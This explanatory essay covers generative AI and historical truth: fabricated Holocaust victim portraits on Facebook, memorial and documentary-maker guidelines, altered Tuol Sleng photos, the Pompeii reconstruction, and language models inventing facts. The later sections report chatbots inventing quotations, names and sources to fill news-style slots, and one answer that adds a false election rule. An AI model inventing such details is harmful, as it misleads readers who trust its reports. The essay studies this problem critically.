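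A request for soldiers of Nazi Germany names a specific army, and historians know a good deal about who belonged to it. A picture of a racially mixed unit misrepresents that army and hides the regime's racism. The same applies to any institution that excluded people. A picture of a diverse 19th-century parliament would hide the barriers that excluded groups faced, even though it might seem generous to them.

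I think the two aims conflict less often than the row over Gemini suggested. Many of the Lawrence strikers were women and recent immigrants, so a generated crowd of interchangeable men would meet neither aim.

Requests that name a period but no place, such as "a person cooking in the 18th century", are the hard cases. The system has to pick a place, and any choice favours some people over others. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite research suggesting that users accept diversity more readily when a system openly explains its context, but they regard the balance as an open problem.

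### How newer generators compare

The HistVis models date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact rates shouldn't be applied to 2026 generators. Current systems can reason about a request and search the web before drawing, so headphones in 18th-century scenes are probably much rarer now. Models may also produce fewer engravings despite prompts for another style, since Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Qwen-Image-Bench* that recent models have largely mastered basic prompt following.

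Knowledge of the world remains a weakness. Qwen-Image-Bench scored 18 generators on "Real-world Fidelity", where a plain pass earns 60 points out of 100. The best model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, averaged 57. That score combines world knowledge with fairness, how well a model draws animals, and other things, so it can't serve as an error rate for history. A model could also make up for weaker knowledge by scoring higher on fairness, the same trade-off that got Google into trouble.

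In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators correctly show the facts that a prompt implies, in subjects from physics to architecture. Google's Nano Banana 2 came first, while Midjourney V7 made attractive pictures that scored lower on knowledge. In a separate trial with 240 prompts, 27% of the pictures passed, compared with 41% when the researchers rewrote the prompts to state the relevant facts. They treat this result as preliminary, because rewriting a prompt also changes what the model has to follow. If it holds for history, people who already know a period can get better pictures of it by describing details such as coats and caps, but people who want a picture in order to learn about the period can't supply those details.

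### Why a picture without mistakes is still not evidence

Suppose a model draws the Lawrence march with every coat, cap and rifle correct. The picture still can't tell anyone what the banner said. Probability theory gives a simple test of whether something is evidence for a claim:

odds after seeing the picture = odds before × P(picture | claim true) ÷ P(picture | claim false)

A photograph of the march would be much more likely to show a slogan if somebody had carried it than if nobody had, so the likelihood ratio is well above 1. A model that invents the slogan would be just as likely to draw it in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the picture doesn't change the odds that somebody carried it. If the model took the slogan from a 1912 newspaper, the newspaper is the evidence, and viewers would do better to read that.

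Checking a generated picture for anachronisms can show that it is wrong, but never that the scene took place. Holocaust memorials, which have to defend a well-documented history against deniers, object to invented pictures for reasons well beyond errors of detail.

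## Fabricated photographs of the Holocaust

The Auschwitz-Birkenau State Museum publishes several short biographies of victims on Facebook every day, many with a photograph. In May 2025 its staff noticed that other pages were copying these posts and giving the victims new faces.

### The "90's History" page

On 22 May the museum publicly condemned one of these pages, "90's History". Its operators had taken names, dates and biographical facts from the museum's posts, reworded them and added generated black-and-white portraits, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*. The museum had posted a grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz in 1942, and "90's History" replaced it with a polished portrait. Another post showed an invented birthday scene, with a cake, for Léon Gorfinkel, a French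 Jewish child whom the Nazis murdered in the camp.

The accurate details in these posts made the pictures more misleading. A reader who looked up Waterman-de Jong would have found that her name and dates matched the museum's records, and so had more reason to trust the portrait. To recognize the portrait as fake, the reader needed the real photograph, which the post had left out.

The museum warned that even "well-meaning" sharing of such pictures could lead people to confuse history with fiction, according to The Jerusalem Post. The museum also reported the page to Meta, Facebook's owner, which said the content broke none of its rules.

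### Invented lives and invented people

Other pages changed the biographies as well. Journalists at the fact-checking outlet Provereno examined nearly a dozen pages for EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025). The names often belonged to real victims in the database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust remembrance centre, but the dates, places and circumstances of death were fictional. Several posts with different portraits described a Bluma Kestenberg, born in Kraków in 1928. Yad Vashem lists two women of that name, born in 1889 and 1909, neither in Kraków.

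The posts also included sentimental details, such as a boy who played chess with his grandfather. Almost nobody can check such details, though readers can check a date of birth against a database. Pawel Sawicki, the museum's spokesman, said that the museum generally has no information about these people's lives, so the most moving details in such posts usually have the least evidence to support them.

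The best-known invented victim is a curly-haired girl on a tricycle, whom a Facebook post presented as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old Berliner who died at Auschwitz. Malay Mail's *‘Fantasy-land Auschwitz’* (2025) reports that AFP found no such victim. Yad Vashem had a record of a Hanni Lore or Hannelore Kaufmann, but she lived in western Germany and died at Sobibor. Nobody has established whether the shared name is deliberate or a coincidence. Either way, anyone who searches for the real girl may find the invented one. The databases of victims have no match for a second girl, Yvette Kahn.

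Survivors and their families can sometimes correct the record themselves. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, an AAP FactCheck report of 31 August 2026 (Summers, 2026), covers posts about Australians. One post showed an eight-year-old boy who was supposed to be Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland. Kraus said the boy didn't look like him and lacked the glasses he wore at that age. He also denied the post's claims that he was born in Czechoslovakia in 1936 and that the Nazis deported his family to Auschwitz. He said of the post, "It is made up, but not totally." His family had been on a train to Auschwitz, but the train changed course after bombs destroyed a bridge.

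Relatives of two other survivors, Olga Horak and Eddie Jaku, also rejected the pictures of them. A portrait of a third, Regina Zielinski, seemed to be based on a photograph of another survivor. Fact-checkers found these errors because they could ask people who knew the faces, but for most victims, nobody who would recognize them is still alive.

A generated picture of a violinist at Auschwitz, with an invented story about a Czech prisoner called "Hank", got over 12,000 shares from a single Facebook page. EBU Spotlight's *Auschwitz Memorial steps in over viral AI photo of violinist* notes that his violin had only three strings. In Ynet's *AI-generated Holocaust images pose a new threat to historical truth*, the historian Tobias Ebbrecht-Hartmann describes a subtler case, a picture of a nurse carrying a smiling girl between barbed-wire fences, with a caption that places them at the Ravensbrück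 camp. He could find almost no verifiable information about the nurse, and the landscape looks nothing like Ravensbrück.

Anyone who takes this picture for a photograph must believe that someone with a camera stood in front of the nurse while she and the women behind her looked calmly into the lens. In a Nazi camp, the photographer would most likely have been an SS man. Ebbrecht-Hartmann points out that many authentic photographs show the perpetrators' point of view, which generated ones lack. Viewers can therefore get a false idea of who could take pictures in the camps, even if they forget the nurse. Deutschlandfunk Kultur's *KI-Bilder untergraben das Gedenken* adds that the fakes suggest the camps were thoroughly photographed, although few pictures from before liberation exist.

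The historian Alina Bothe, who has catalogued photographs of Nazi deportations with her team, says the hardest pictures to judge are real ones in which someone has changed only a few details. Often she can judge these only from the historical context.

### Income and revisionism

The memorials say some people publish such posts to earn money from engagement, and others to change what the public believes about Nazi crimes.

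The evidence for the first motive is good. Facebook pays selected creators according to the views, reactions, comments and shares that their posts attract. Provereno cites an estimate of $0.0065 per engagement and applies it to one "90's History" post about Holocaust victims:

(9,600 likes + 1,270 comments + 970 shares) × $0.0065 ≈ $77

That is a lot for one post, since most creators earn $10–20 a day. The pages posted 10 to 50 times a day. Their histories also fit a business better than a cause. "90's History" had been the official page of the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office until March 2024, and the company named as running it does not appear in any US business registry.

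The BBC traced many of the pictures to creators in Pakistan who work together closely. Fazal Rahman, a creator there who doesn't make Holocaust pictures but belongs to the same Facebook groups as people who do, said that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month, and that a view from the West was worth about eight times as much as one from Asia. At first he didn't know what the word "Holocaust" meant. Provereno, which looked at fewer pages, found independent operators in several countries and no central network. Neither investigation could confirm what any page had earned.

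Evidence for deliberate revision is thinner. CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026) reports that Jens-Christian Wagner, who heads the foundation for the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, described pictures of "well-fed prisoners" as an attempt to suggest that the camps weren't so bad. He may be right about some of them, but the pictures alone don't show who made them or why. A TikTok video titled "Asked AI to show me what it was like as a prisoner of Auschwitz" showed rosy-faced prisoners and fairly comfortable bunks, and got more than 74,000 likes. Its maker may simply have posted what the model produced. Image models and platforms also restrict violent content, which would tend to make the camps look milder whatever the user wanted.

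Makhortykh (2026), in *The Mnemonic Paradox*, thinks the creators' motives probably range from self-expression and profit to genocide denial, but often remain unclear because many creators are anonymous. The motive affects which remedy could work. Cutting off payment should discourage someone who posts only for profit, but it won't stop a committed denier. The motive matters less to whether a post is disinformation, because a page operator with no opinion about the Holocaust still intends to deceive when he presents a generated face as an archive photograph.

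### The memorials' open letter

German memorials, archives and museums made the problem a public campaign on 13 January 2026. In Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), signatories including the Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald, Dachau and Neuengamme memorials made five demands of platform operators:

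- act against AI content that distorts history without waiting for users to report it
- let users report such content as misinformation
- exclude the accounts that spread it from all monetisation programmes
- label all AI-generated content, and remove it if it breaks the labelling rule
- work with memorials, archives and experts on better detection

The signatories don't oppose AI as such and wrote that it can be useful in historical education.

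Two weeks later, Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, said that no American social media company had replied. TikTok had promised to exclude the accounts from monetisation and introduce "automated verification". The German culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, backed the call for labels and removal. According to Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook*, Meta later told German television that it had deleted some reported accounts for inauthentic behaviour and that AI content was technically hard to spot.

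Meta had given the BBC a similar answer in 2025. It removed several pages and groups for impersonation or for trading in pages, but said the pictures themselves did not break its rules. On that reasoning, a page that posted the same invented victims without impersonating anyone or being traded could have stayed online.

The best figures on what happened next come from the Hamburg foundation's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (Possin, 2026), which collected 50 pictures and 50 videos of concentration camps that 60 Facebook accounts had posted between 1 June and 7 August 2026. Meta had labelled 52% of the pictures as AI-generated but only 16% of the videos, and 56% of the posts had no label from either Meta or the account. Possin searched first for posts about Neuengamme and limited the number he took from any one account, so these aren't rates for Facebook as a whole. They do show that a search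 could turn up many unlabelled fakes months after the letter.

### The case against sympathetic pictures

Many of these posts express sorrow for the victims, and some get the history roughly right, but the memorials still object to them for several reasons.

One objection is that the invented face takes the place of a real one. This objection doesn't depend on what viewers believe. The portrait on "90's History" shows an invented person instead of Waterman-de Jong, whose real photograph survives. The objection also applies where no photograph survives. Camp guards took the photographs belonging to Chajka Brander, a survivor who was 100 in 2025, and she no longer remembers what her father looked like. Her granddaughter told AFP that an AI picture can't bring that image back.

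The dilution argument concerns the archive as a whole. Suppose that someone who can't tell real pictures from generated ones comes across g genuine photographs of a camp and f fakes. The chance that any one of these pictures is genuine is then

g ÷ (g + f)

An SS album from Ravensbrück holds 92 photographs. If all of them were circulating alongside 828 fakes, a photograph picked at random from the combined set would have a 10% chance of being real. The BBC found history pages posting more than 50 times a day, though not only about camps. At that rate, one page devoted to Ravensbrück could post 828 fakes in 17 days.

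The calculation applies only to people who judge a picture by its looks. Anyone who checks where a picture came from can still rely on a photograph that an archive has catalogued, so dilution threatens casual viewers much more than historians. Ebbrecht-Hartmann fears that fakes will gradually become reference points in visual archives too. That could happen if, for instance, an image generator with web search used the picture of the nurse as a reference for Ravensbrück, but he doesn't cite an archive that has already taken in a fake.

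There is some direct evidence that doubt spreads to genuine pictures. Sawicki told the BBC that people had begun to comment on the museum's own posts that the photographs were AI-generated. The museum reads those comments, so this is a first-hand report of the predicted harm. But Sawicki gave no numbers, and someone who wrongly calls a photograph fake may still accept that the Holocaust happened.

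Sawicki also warned that deniers could point to the fake victims and claim that the rest are fabricated too. That would not follow, because no historian relies on these portraits, but it could still persuade people who don't know what the historical record consists of. The open letter's signatories also claim that each post undermines the credibility of memorials and archives. They give no example of a denier using a sympathetic fake in this way, so the concern about deniers is reasonable but so far unproven.

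Possin's collection suggests a further problem that appears only across many pictures. Solidarity among prisoners featured in 33% of the posts and grateful prisoners with their liberators in 28%, while only 11% showed anyone dead or badly injured. People did share bread in the camps, and a single picture of it may be fair, but a feed full of such pictures makes it look as if kindness usually prevailed there. Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down, which differs somewhat from the open letter's complaint that AI content minimises and trivialises history.

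### Scarce photographs and new audiences

Someone could still defend fabricated photographs on the grounds that few real ones exist, that most victims left no picture anyone can show, and that an emotionally moving image reaches people who would otherwise learn nothing. Public knowledge of the Holocaust is low in several countries, as Makhortykh notes, so reaching more people would do a lot of good.

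A shortage of photographs doesn't justify the best-documented fabrications, because "90's History" replaced photographs that existed. Real photographs of Anne Frank also exist, and AAP's *History being rewritten with AI images of The Beatles, Auschwitz liberation* compares them with a generated picture of her at her desk in 1941. Where no photograph exists, its absence is part of the history, because the Nazis destroyed families along with their belongings.

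The evidence for wide reach is mixed. The violinist and the TikTok video drew large audiences, but the median post in Possin's collection got 115 likes, and none of the posts there went viral. Likes also don't show that anyone learned anything, and some may come from bots.

These viewers would also probably learn something about the Holocaust without the fakes. Educators writing in Vielfalt-Mediathek's *Holocaust als Meme* (2025) report strong interest in Nazi history, especially among young people. In a 2025 survey by Makhortykh and Victoria Vziatysheva, 18.6% of US respondents and 12.7% of German ones said they had used chatbots to find information about the Holocaust. According to Provereno, when someone likes a Yad Vashem post, Facebook shows them more posts about victims, most likely from other pages. If that is typical, the fakes partly compete for people who were already interested.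 Settling the matter would require comparing what people know after seeing invented pictures with what they know after seeing real ones, and no study cited by either side does this.

The outreach argument is stronger for projects that start from testimony. The UK's National Holocaust Centre and Museum interviewed 11 survivors so that visitors could question AI-assisted versions of them. One was Steven Mendelsson, who came to Britain on the Kindertransport and has since died. Robert Williams of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance warns that even commemorative uses of AI may add to a sense that the history is fabricated. But Mendelsson gave the interviews himself, so the museum can check the AI version against what he said.

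## How museums and documentary makers mark what they reconstruct

The National Holocaust Centre has interviews with a witness to check its work against, but most people who reconstruct the past do not. Archaeologists who model a Roman house from its foundations have to guess at the roof, and documentary makers stage scenes that nobody filmed. Both professions did this long before image models existed, and both have written rules for telling the audience which parts are guesses.

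### The London Charter and paradata

Beacham (2011) points out in *Concerning the Paradox of Paradata* that written history has always mixed fact and conjecture. A writer can mark the conjecture with a "probably" or a footnote, but a computer model of a temple has no equivalent, because the guessed columns look as solid as the surviving ones.

Scholars conceived the London Charter in 2006 to make such models more rigorous, according to Denard (2012), in *A New Introduction to the London Charter*. The current version dates from February 2009. Under the London Charter's *Principle 4*, the makers of a visualisation should publish:

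- what it tries to show (the site as it stands, a restoration based on evidence, or a hypothetical reconstruction) and how uncertain it is
- a complete list of sources and where they came from
- the decisions that led from the sources to the picture, including the creative ones
- which guesses depend on other guesses, and why the makers made them

Specialists use the term paradata for the record of the decisions and reasoning behind what a file shows. Metadata describes the file itself, for instance its author and date.

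The Spanish Society of Virtual Archaeology's *International Principles of Virtual Archaeology* (2011), better known as the Seville Principles, apply the Charter's ideas to archaeology. *The principles of the Seville Charter* (López Menchero and Grande, 2018) gives their definitions of virtual reconstruction and virtual recreation. A reconstruction recovers a building or object from physical remains, reasonable comparisons and expert studies. A recreation recovers a whole site at a given moment, including its landscape and customs, so it usually needs far more conjecture. Adding the strikers to a model of the Lawrence mills would turn it from a reconstruction into a recreation.

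These principles have been harder to apply than to agree on. ICOMOS, the International Council on Monuments and Sites, ratified the Seville Principles in 2017, but *Project to Operationalize the Seville Principles* (2025) was still proposing an oversight committee and a website to put them into practice. Some researchers colour each part of a model by the strength of the evidence for it, but few reconstructions use this colouring.

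### A record for one street

Suppose a museum wants to model one block of a mill street in Lawrence during the strike. Its (imaginary) sources are an insurance map from 1911, a photograph of the mill's north end, and a newspaper report that soldiers stood along the kerb. The paradata might begin like this:

| Part of the street | What the model shows | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill, ground plan | Long building by the canal | Insurance map | Documented |
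| Mill front, north end | Five storeys, arched windows | Photograph | Documented |
| Mill front, south end | The same windows, continued | Assumption that the front was regular | Inferred |
| Shop opposite | Grocer's with a striped awning | Grocers' shops in nearby towns | Conjecture |
| Soldiers | Twelve men along the kerb | Newspaper, which gives no number | Presence documented, number guessed |
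| Strikers' banner | Blank cloth | No source for the wording | Left open |

The awning rests on two guesses. If the museum thinks there is a 70% chance that the shop was a grocer's, and a 60% chance that a grocer's there had an awning, the chance of a grocer's with an awning is

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

If a curator later finds a street directory listing a barber at that address, she can use the record of the modeller's reasoning to remove the awning and anything else that depended on the grocer. Without the record, she would have to work out that reasoning from the picture.

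Small doubts also add up across a picture. If it contains 20 independent details and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This is only a rough guide, because the details of a real street aren't independent. But it shows why a caption such as "based on historical evidence" can be true of every detail even when the picture probably contains an error.

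An image model that draws the same street from a one-line prompt produces no such record, because nobody decided on the awning and there is no reasoning to write down. The museum could check each object in the finished picture against its sources and mark those without support, but that would probably take about as much research as building a reconstruction from evidence.

### What documentary makers agreed on

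Rachel Antell finds archive material for documentaries. In an interview with Mirsky (2024), *Will AI ruin documentaries?*, she recalls noticing, in one film's rough cut, a photograph she had searched for without success. The production team told her they had generated it. They didn't plan to tell viewers, because lawyers had found no law that seemed to require it.

Antell and two colleagues founded the Archival Producers Alliance in 2023. Its *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024) is a voluntary code for filmmakers, funders and distributors. It covers altered archive material and entirely synthetic scenes.

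The alliance encourages filmmakers to keep archive material in its original form, or to alert the audience if they don't. Turning a photograph into moving footage could suggest that a film camera was at the event. Widening a photograph with generative fill may add people or buildings that change its meaning.

The code exempts minor retouching, restoration and enlargement. That exemption looks lenient given that PULSE turned a pixelated image of Barack Obama into a white man's face. The code still covers changes that could mislead the audience about a source's meaning, but an editor who thinks she has only sharpened a face may not notice that the model changed it.

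The alliance asks for the same care over accuracy in synthetic scenes as in traditional re-enactments. It considers generated scenes riskier because they take little time and money to make. They can also be harder to recognise as re-enactments than scenes with actors in costume. In *When unregulated AI re-creates the past* (Los Angeles Times, 2025), the alliance's directors describe a clip OpenAI used to introduce its video model Sora in February 2024. OpenAI called it "Historical footage of California during the Gold Rush", although the Gold Rush ended decades before film cameras existed.

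The code offers several ways to inform viewers, including text on the image, a distinctive frame and a line of narration. The alliance advises against relying only on a notice at the start or end of a film, because people often show excerpts. It also suggests listing AI tools, their versions and the people who wrote the prompts in the end credits.

The alliance wants generated material to carry a temporary watermark during editing. It also wants an internal cue sheet that lists every AI element with its prompt, software version, date, reference material and place in the film. A cue sheet is less informative than paradata. For the Lawrence march, it would include the one-line prompt but wouldn't show whether a source supports the slogan on the banner.

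Filmmakers who simulate a real person should also search for genuine material first and consider consent. *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (Squire, 2025) describes a case that the alliance's co-director Stephanie Jenkins considers thoughtful. Haley Watson's documentary *On Top* uses diary entries that its subject, Jaime, wrote before their voice changed. Jaime, who took part throughout, recorded the entries, and an AI tool converted the recording to their earlier voice.

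### Endorsements and new tools

Dozens of documentary and filmmaking organisations have endorsed the code, according to the Video Consortium, which is one of them. Broadcasters have been more cautious. *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, an article by the alliance's directors on the standards site of the American public broadcaster PBS, describes the code as closely aligned with PBS's own standards, but this doesn't bind PBS producers to the code. Netflix's public AI rules exclude documentaries, which receive "separate, specific guidance", according to *Animating the Archive* (2026) by Token Runner, a small site that looked for this guidance and found no published version.

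The alliance has since added a tool kit with practical advice on tracking and crediting AI material. The Producers Guild of America's magazine featured the tool kit in its December 2025/January 2026 issue, with a note that the guild had neither vetted nor endorsed it. The Trust in Archives Initiative's *AI Toolkit for Archives* (2026) covers authentication, provenance and shared terms for material that AI has made or altered. The shared terms could help a filmmaker who licenses a picture from an archive and needs to know about earlier changes to it.

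### Photographs that blink

Ava DuVernay's Netflix documentary *14th*, about the constitutional amendment on birthright citizenship, was a test case for the code's advice on altered photographs in autumn 2026. The film adds depth and movement to old photographs of enslaved and newly freed African Americans. TheWrap's *'14th' Review* compared the effect to necromancy. A Decider reviewer, quoted by Token Runner, wrote that the people in the pictures "blink, laugh, and fidget".

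DuVernay answered that her team had only animated public-domain photographs, and had not fabricated a person or put words in anyone's mouth (Just Jared, *Ava DuVernay Defends Using AI in New '14th' Netflix Documentary*, 2026). She said she wanted to recreate the effect of a stereoscope, a viewer popular around the time of the Civil War (quoted in Awards Daily, *Backlash for Ava Duvernay But Not Alex Gibney for AI Use?*, 2026).

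The comparison to a stereoscope justifies adding depth better than it justifies adding movement. A stereoscope combines two photographs taken from slightly different positions, so the depth comes from the scene itself, but neither photograph records a blink or a laugh. The alliance's code advises particular care when AI makes a real person "say or do" something they did not, which includes an invented laugh. Public domain status means that anyone may copy a photograph, but it doesn't determine what viewers will believe about it.

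Much therefore depends on whether *14th* labels its animated shots for the audience, which Token Runner could not confirm as of 28 October.

### Smiles at Tuol Sleng

Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge held at least 14,000 people in Tuol Sleng, a former school in Phnom Penh, and killed nearly all of them. Guards photographed the prisoners on arrival. In April 2021 the news site VICE published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish artist, together with prison portraits he had colourised. People who compared the colourised portraits with the originals found that some of the victims were now smiling.

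The article presented the pictures as colourisations and did not disclose any change of expression. Loughrey guessed that women in the portraits smiled more than men because the people in the room had spoken to the women differently. Readers therefore got a historical explanation for expressions that do not appear in some of the original photographs.

Cambodia's culture ministry demanded that the pictures come down and threatened legal action. VICE removed the article within days and acknowledged that Loughrey had manipulated the photographs beyond colourising them.

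The change he made matters more than the tool he used. A prisoner's expression is among the few things these photographs record about how that person faced the guards. The added colour is conjecture too, but viewers who knew the pictures were colourised could discount it, while they had no reason to suspect that the mouths had been altered.

### The running man of Pompeii

A generated picture of a man who died in the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 had a better reception in April 2026. The Archaeological Park of Pompeii made it with the University of Padua after excavators found two skeletons outside the Porta Stabia, one of the city's gates. According to Coin Hoards of the Roman Empire, the two men lay about 1.5 metres apart but at different levels in the volcanic deposit, so they probably reached the spot at different times.

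The picture shows the older man. Smithsonian magazine's *This Man Fled Pompeii as Mount Vesuvius Erupted* puts him in his mid-30s. He had a lamp, an iron ring, ten bronze coins and a large terracotta mortar. The excavation report, *Il rinvenimento di due vittime dell'eruzione fuori porta Stabia a Pompei* (2026), concludes that he was covering his head with the mortar, which has clear fractures. Pliny the Younger described people tying pillows to their heads as protection against the falling stones.

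In the picture the man runs along a debris-covered road with the mortar over his head while Vesuvius erupts behind him. The mortar is documented, and its use as a shield is a reasonable inference. His pose depends on that inference, since a man carrying the mortar for some other reason would probably not have held it over his head. CBS News' *Archaeologists at Pompeii use AI to reveal the face of a victim* (2026) overstates what a skeleton can show. Bones can guide the shape of a face, but they don't preserve the terrified look in a later video version, which Bassi (2026) describes in *AI makes Pompeii victim's final moments look shockingly real*.

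The park announced that AI had made the picture, and its social media post described the video as an experimental prototype meant to make the findings accessible to non-experts. According to Finestre sull'Arte's *Pompeii, artificial intelligence reconstructs for the first time the escape*, the park's online journal covers both the finds and the experiment with AI. This gives specialists something to check, as the London Charter intends. But a casual viewer still can't tell from the video that there is better evidence for the mortar than for the face.

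*AI e archeologia pubblica*, an article in the University of Padua's magazine Il Bo Live, reports that the Padua team distinguishes documented reconstruction from interpretive and evocative images. It also claims that AI does not invent the past but generates controlled visual interpretations. That claim is too strong for a picture with this much invented detail.

Most of the recorded approval comes from people connected with the project, such as the excavators, the park's director and the Italian culture minister. longform.social reports that the philosopher Luciano Floridi, an outsider, welcomed it but warned that AI produces hypotheses, not truths. Ta Nea's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «ζωντανεύει» άνδρα που σκοτώθηκε στην καταστροφή της Πομπηίας* (2026) reports that some social media users complained that the AI had "just painted a picture". They have a point, because the picture adds no evidence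 to what the excavators found.

Better disclosure only partly explains why the two cases went so differently. Nobody can mistake the Pompeii picture for a photograph from AD 79, whereas the Tuol Sleng portraits were real photographs and viewers could still trust them as such after they were altered. The Cambodian victims also have living relatives. A caption such as "smiles added by the artist" would have removed the deception, but the families and the ministry would very likely still have objected.

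### Rules for software and rules for editors

A generator could follow some of these rules automatically. It can save the prompt, model version, date and reference pictures without anyone filling in a cue sheet. It can also keep the original next to an altered version. According to Token Runner, Google did this when it animated a motorcycle museum's photographs and let visitors switch back to the archive image.

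Colourising software could even rule out added smiles by design. It can store a picture as a brightness channel L and two colour channels, a and b. If the program copies L from the original photograph and lets the model supply only the colours, the result is

colourised picture = (L from the photograph, a and b from the model)

A model that only adds colour to a photograph can't add a smile, because the shape of the mouth is recorded in the brightness channel, which the model leaves unchanged. It can still give a shirt the wrong colour. General-purpose image models redraw the whole picture, so they can change shapes too, but software could compare their output with the original and highlight every area that changed.

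Other rules require a person to apply them. Software can flag a changed face, but an editor has to decide whether the change alters the photograph's meaning, and the alliance leaves that decision to filmmakers in each case. Someone also has to ask relatives for consent, or decide that a picture shouldn't exist at all.

A person also needs to check the sources in a paradata record. A language model could fill in the table for the Lawrence street in seconds, with a plausible source for every awning and window. But it might invent the sources too, so somebody would still have to compare them with the insurance map.

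## Invented facts in prose written as report, biography or record

A language model may invent sources for a paradata table because the table has a column for them. News reports, biographies and archive documents similarly have places where readers expect a date, a name, a quotation or a reference, and a model writing in one of these forms tends to fill them in whether or not it has the information.

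### How a news report gets its facts

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot without web search for a newspaper report on the Lawrence march, and the answer begins like this (the people, numbers and quotation are made up for this example):

> LAWRENCE, Mass., Jan. 18, 1912. About 3,000 striking mill hands marched along Canal Street yesterday. "My children have had no meat since Christmas," said Rosa Bianchi, 34, a spinner. Captain Henry Doyle of the militia said his men had made eleven arrests.

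| Slot | What fills it | How a reporter would have got it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and route | 17 January, Canal Street | By watching the march |
| Size of the crowd | About 3,000 | By counting, or asking the police |
| Quotation | No meat since Christmas | From notes of a conversation |
| Speaker | Rosa Bianchi, 34, a spinner | By asking her |
| Official | Captain Henry Doyle | By interviewing him |
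| Arrests | Eleven | From Doyle or the police records |

The pupil supplied only the town and the march, and the model added details typical of such events from its training data, including poor families, Italian surnames and soldiers. Many of these details are therefore reasonable guesses about the strikers in general, but the report presents them as facts about one woman and one afternoon.

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, giving each possible continuation a probability based on the text so far. Once it has written a quotation followed by "said", a speaker has to come next. Suppose names get 98% of the probability at that point, and phrases such as "a woman who would not give her name" get the other 2%. The model will then write a name 98% of the time, even if no single name has more than a 1% chance. If the context had required the name of the US president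 at the time, nearly all the probability would have gone to William Howard Taft. Readers see only the name the model picked, so they can't tell that Bianchi was far less certain than Taft would have been.

Phrases that admit a gap are rare partly because of how people write news. A reporter who doesn't get a speaker's name often drops the quotation, so published reports contain few visible gaps. A model trained on these reports learns what finished text looks like, but that text includes little of what reporters left out because they couldn't confirm it.

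Scoring can encourage guessing too. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is never worse than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is c = 3, it makes sense to answer only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The penalty for a made-up quotation in a newspaper is much higher, as when Janet Cooke's Pulitzer was returned.

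Developers can train a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know something, and it might well have done so if the pupil had asked directly who spoke to reporters that day. It is less likely to do so when asked for a report, because "I don't know who spoke" doesn't belong in a news story. The pupil could make gaps acceptable by asking for square brackets wherever a fact is missing.

Models also invent the details expected in other kinds of writing. Biographies usually describe a childhood, which may be why the Facebook posts about Holocaust victims included a boy playing chess with his grandfather. Official letters usually have a reference number and a signature, and image models can now add the letterhead, as in a fake government memo that Brennan Center researchers obtained from a chatbot.

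A correct explanation can still include invented supporting detail. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes how he and his colleagues gave six chatbots false claims about elections, which all six consistently refused to endorse. But when the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude's answer listed the checks that make this implausible and falsely included a rule that ballots are counted only when party observers are present. No state requires this. A reader who agreed with the conclusion would have had little reason to check that detail.

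### Ten books that nobody wrote

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, only five of which were real, according to KPBS (2025). One of the invented books was *The Rainmakers*, set in a near-future American West where artificial rain has become a luxury. The list attributed it to Percival Everett, a real novelist who had just won a Pulitzer Prize. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* gives another example, *Tidewater*, attributed to Isabel Allende.

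The authors' names made the titles more believable, much as accurate dates did for the invented portraits of Holocaust victims. A reader who looked up Everett would have found a prize-winning novelist. The plot summary also helped, because people don't usually expect a description of a book that doesn't exist. The five real books included Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine* and Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*, both decades old and widely discussed. A model is more likely to get a title right if it appeared often in the training data, so this fits the explanation from probabilities. However, a single list of 15 books can't establish that explanation.

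Nobody seems to have meant to deceive readers. Fortune (2025) reports that the writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and hadn't checked its output. King Features, which distributed the supplement, fired him. In an email quoted in WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, he took full responsibility and said that newspapers trust the content they buy to be accurate.

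That trust explains how the list got into print. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a follow-up report in which a vice president of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said nobody there had reviewed the supplement. The company didn't usually review inserts from King Features, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher. Anyone could have checked all 15 titles in a library catalogue in a few minutes.

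### Seven reporters who did not exist

An Iranian influence operation published articles under the names of invented authors. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, calls the operation "Bogus Bylines". The company identified almost 100 articles under seven made-up bylines, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The articles became more frequent after the war between the US and Iran began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI's count of roughly a dozen outlets, while Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026) reports 20 or more.

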